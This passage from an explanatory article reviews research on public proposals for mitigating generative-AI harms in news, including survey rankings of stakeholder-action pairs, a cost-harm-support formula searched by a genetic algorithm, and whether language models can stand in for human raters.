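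They recommend the method for brainstorming, when policymakers are deciding which options deserve a pilot programme or another costly trial. They also want policy experts to check whether the effects in the stories are plausible. This is a reasonable way to use the method, since it costs little to run.

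## What did the public want done, and how can the proposals be ranked?

The 2023 survey also asked its writers for remedies. Many had already written a remedy into the plot without anyone asking them to. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the suggestions into four kinds:

- Technical fixes, such as automated fact-checking and identity checks. In one consumer's story, a photo-editing app starts asking for photo ID, so that people can alter only pictures of themselves.
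- Collective action, such as protest, public debate and education.
- Legal action, such as regulation, lawsuits and independent oversight.
- Restoring journalistic quality, through human fact-checking, ethical guidelines or a return to reporting without AI.

Protest was the most common form of collective action in the stories, but nobody mentioned it when asked directly what should be done. The usual answers were regulation, ethical guidelines, public education and not using generative AI at all. This difference may be because a protest makes a better plot than a set of guidelines.

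As far as the researchers knew, some ideas were new to the debate about the AI Act. One was to let only vetted staff use generative AI, and another was to keep it out of reporting on politics and war. A developer proposed a standards body with members from companies and civil society. Kieslich and colleagues ruled out a total ban, which could conflict with freedom of expression and economic freedoms, but they didn't ask anyone to compare the proposals.

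### Forty people propose, 86 people rate

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, ran two surveys in the United States. They started with the ten of fifty harms that raters had scored worst in 2024. One author, an expert on regulation, then replaced three of these with others that seemed easier to address through policy.

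Forty people each read three of GPT-4's stories and suggested four measures per story. Each measure was a stakeholder-action pair, which names who should act and what they should do. The researchers had 228 pairs left after merging similar suggestions and dropping those that no policy could bring about, such as families intervening when a relative is addicted to AI content.

The government would act in 27 percent of the participants' proposals, technology companies in 26 percent, and news publishers in 21 percent. They also proposed actions for schools and unions, which AI regulation mostly leaves out.

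Another 86 people then rated the pairs for agreement, from 1 to 7, and for priority, which the researchers scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Average agreement was 5.65, and 48 percent of the priority ratings were "high". The government did much worse than in the first survey. It accounted for only 10 percent of the fifty top-ranked pairs (five for each harm), compared with 36 percent for news publishers, 22 percent for technology companies and 18 percent for schools. Fact-checking was the most common action in the top-ranked pairs, and "ban" and "limit" were the most common words in the lowest-ranked ones.

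Barnett and colleagues suggest that this reflects the American preference for self-regulation. Their lists contain several near-matches, in which companies do something themselves in one version and the government requires it in the other. Average agreement was lower for the government version each time:

| Measure | Harm | Companies do it themselves | Government requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made news | Sensationalism | 6.67 | 6.12 |
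| Don't replace human workers with AI | Unemployment | 5.08 | 4.18 |
| Limit AI in news | Misinformation | 5.69 | 4.29 |
| Stop publishing AI-written stories | Sensationalism | 5.60 | 4.22 |

Only about 16 people rated each pair, so the exact gaps between scores are uncertain. But compulsory labels scored higher than the voluntary version of any other measure in the table, which is mildly encouraging for a law like Article 50.

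But the preference for voluntary action fits badly with the cost-cutting newsrooms in the 2023 stories, because fact-checkers cost money. A high rating shows that people want publishers to check facts, but it doesn't show who would pay.

Although many of the stories were about job loss, the raters were lukewarm about most of the 16 remedies for unemployment. Only one, that publishers should employ people to fact-check AI, had an average agreement above 6. A universal basic income for people who had lost their jobs to AI scored 4.33.

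### Fact sheets for policymakers

Barnett and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the ratings for each harm into a one-page policy fact sheet. The sheets group the measures by actor and separate those with broad support from those that were contentious or unpopular. Helberger, who has served on expert committees for the European Commission and Parliament, advised on the content and checked whether the sheets were useful, but no policymaker took part in this review.

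The published example, on unemployment, shows a risk of having a model write the summary. Retraining by schools and limits on AI by publishers had the same priority score, 2.06, and almost the same agreement, 5.59 and 5.53. But GPT-4o listed retraining as a "moderate priority" and the limits among the "less useful actions", and a busy official would probably remember those labels rather than the scores.

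Some of the popular proposals are also dangerous. Raters ranked government legal action against people who intentionally spread fake news fourth in priority among 22 measures for misinformation. Barnett and colleagues warn that penalties for false information could lead to mass censorship, because the party in power would decide what is false. They kept such proposals in their original form to show what people had asked for, but they don't endorse any individual one. A ranking by popularity can't reveal this kind of problem, and in the next study the researchers gave experts a veto.

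### A formula for choosing between measures

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, the group looked for the best combination of measures against each of three harms. They had 31 possible measures for political manipulation, 16 for unemployment and 26 for sensationalism. They scored each list of measures with a formula:

F = αM − βC + γD

- M is the fall in perceived harm. A language model rewrites three stories as if the listed measures were law, then rates both versions. For each story, the researchers add 0.65 times the fall in severity to 0.35 times the fall in magnitude. M is the average over the three stories.
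- C is the total cost. The four authors each rated what a measure would cost the actor named in it, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They averaged their ratings for each measure and added up the averages for the list. If any of them thought a measure legally or technically nonviable, it got a 4, and the search excluded it whenever cost counted.
- D is average public support. Each measure's support is its mean priority times its mean agreement from the 2025 survey, so it can range from 1 to 21.

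The user chooses the weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1. The terms have different units, so the researchers drew 1,000 random lists for each harm and expressed every value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of those lists.

Suppose a list against political manipulation contains one measure, that publishers disclose any use of AI. Its cost is 1 and its support is 19.74. Now add lessons in digital literacy at school, with a cost of 3 and support of 18.04. Total cost rises from 1 to 4 (an ordinary sum, not the code for a nonviable measure), and average support falls from 19.74 to 18.89. The longer list is worse on both counts, although the public strongly supports both measures. It can win only if the lessons reduce harm enough to compensate. (The paper's appendix gives disclosure a score of 18.90, which would make the new average 18.47, but support still falls.)

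The formula favors short lists because it sums costs but averages support. Every extra measure adds cost, and average support is highest when a list contains only the most popular measure. The researchers averaged support so that a list couldn't score well just by including everything. But their scaling strengthens the advantage of short lists, because averages over several measures vary less than individual scores do, and one very popular measure can score several standard deviations above a typical list. Equal weights therefore still favor short lists.

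The measures people rated also differ from those the model simulated. The 86 raters judged what companies and schools "should" do, but in the prompt for rewriting the stories, the measures "were enacted via legislation" and "should" becomes "must". The near-matches from 2025 suggest that people would have supported some of these measures less as laws. The experts called a government requirement to label AI journalism nonviable but gave labelling by publishers the lowest possible cost rating, and the simulation treats labelling by publishers as law too.

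### Can a model stand in for the raters?

People couldn't rate every story the search produces, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini, which also rewrote the stories, rate them. They told it to imagine five judges, including a venture capitalist, a concerned citizen and a professor, and used the combination of judges that best matched human ratings. As a test, 109 US residents rated 18 stories. The correlation between the model's ratings and theirs was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

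Those figures are respectable, but the test covered only 18 stories, so the true correlation for severity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The model was also less accurate where people disagreed more. And the judges' instructions included the statement that "subtle or ignored disclosures are weak mitigations", a view on labelling that the public may not share.

The researchers checked whether the choice of model mattered. Two Claude models gave lower scores overall, but the drop in scores from the original to the rewritten stories did not differ significantly between models. The researchers also found no sign that o3-mini matched one demographic group better than another.

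Evidence from other surveys is mixed. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a favorable result from a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, in which synthetic shoppers reached about 90 percent of human survey reliability. The study compared answers to hypothetical questions about personal-care products, not actual purchases.

Public opinion seems harder for AI to simulate. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that AI "digital twins" of survey respondents estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that they tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026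 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic polls in 14 races typically missed the margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) helps explain the pattern. The researchers gave four models the demographic details of real respondents and asked for those people's answers. The models reproduced overall totals reasonably well, but they predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually answer. They also stereotyped heavily. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models did no better.

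Barnett and her co-authors use their model to estimate an average rating for a story, not to imitate particular groups, so the findings on stereotyping apply only indirectly. They also say they oppose simulating public opinion as baseline data, and the proposals and support scores in their study all come from people. This is a fair defense of D, but M still depends on the model's ratings of stories that no human panel has rated. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, which presents a new method for generating synthetic answers, warns that they "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions" (2026). Using the model's ratings to shortlist proposals for further study is probably consistent with that warning, but using them to make a final choice of law isn't.

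### How the search works

Thirty-one measures can form over 2 billion different lists, or about 4 million without the nine that the experts ruled out. The researchers couldn't test them all, so they used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. For political manipulation it works like this:

1. Create 201 random lists and score each with the formula.
2. Pick two "parent" lists at random, giving higher-scoring lists a better chance.
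3. Usually (80 percent of the time), swap a section between the parents to make two new lists. Otherwise copy them unchanged.
4. Give each measure in the new lists a 3 percent chance of switching from included to excluded, or the reverse.
5. Repeat until there is a full new generation, which always keeps the three best lists from the previous one.
6. Score the new generation and start again, stopping when several generations bring no improvement.

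This finds good lists but doesn't guarantee the best one. A run for one harm and one set of weights cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

### What the different weights produced

The researchers tried several sets of weights. These are the averages across the three harms:

| Emphasis | α (harm) | β (cost) | γ (support) | Measures chosen | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
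| Mostly support | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Mostly cost | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Support ignored | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Mostly harm | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Cost ignored | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

With equal weights, the policies contained one or two measures, as expected from the formula. For political manipulation, the only measure was that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data.

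The extra measures seem to add little. Eleven measures cut severity by 1.76 points, while one or two cut it by 1.28. The first measure may account for most of the reduction, but, as in the 2024 study, some of it may come from the rewriting itself. The search adds to this problem because it picks the highest of many imperfect scores, so some winning lists will have won partly by luck.

One of the published stories shows how a score could fall while the harm remains. Jenna, a journalist, has lost her job to AI. In the rewritten version, the law requires publishers to strengthen the human element in journalism and limit their use of AI. Jenna now enjoys the warmth of the stories in her old newspaper, but she still doesn't work there.

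Few unemployment measures were chosen, too, when the researchers searched for one policy against all three harms. With equal weights, the resulting lists averaged eight of the 62 distinct measures, and only two of the chosen measures came from the unemployment list. The formula scores unemployment measures lower because they have low public support, even if nothing else would help people like Jenna.

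When the researchers ignored cost, 67 percent of runs included at least one measure that the experts had called nonviable, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent facts. They take this as evidence that expert judgment is needed and recommend that real users exclude nonviable measures from the start.

That puts a lot of weight on the experts, who were the four authors. They agreed only moderately with one another, and any one of them could veto a measure. Some results are hard to reconcile. A national government campaign about the harms of AI-generated news is rated nonviable under sensationalism, while a government campaign about the harms of AI gets the lowest possible cost score under manipulation. A government order for companies and publishers to check facts also gets a cost score of just 1, because the authors counted only the burden on the actor named. Fact-checking every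 story scores 3 when publishers are the named actor.

The researchers call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that their survey participants weren't representative and that no policymaker has tested the method. Anyone using it in practice, they say, should consult the people a policy would affect and appoint a suitable panel. They also suggest working in stages. Experts would first remove nonviable measures, and the algorithm would search for the greatest reduction in harm. Experts would then estimate the costs, and the public would vote on what remained. This would avoid the formula's bias toward short lists, since neither cost nor support would affect the search. But the public would vote only after the model's ratings had been used to narrow the list, so a popular measure that the model underrated might never reach the vote.
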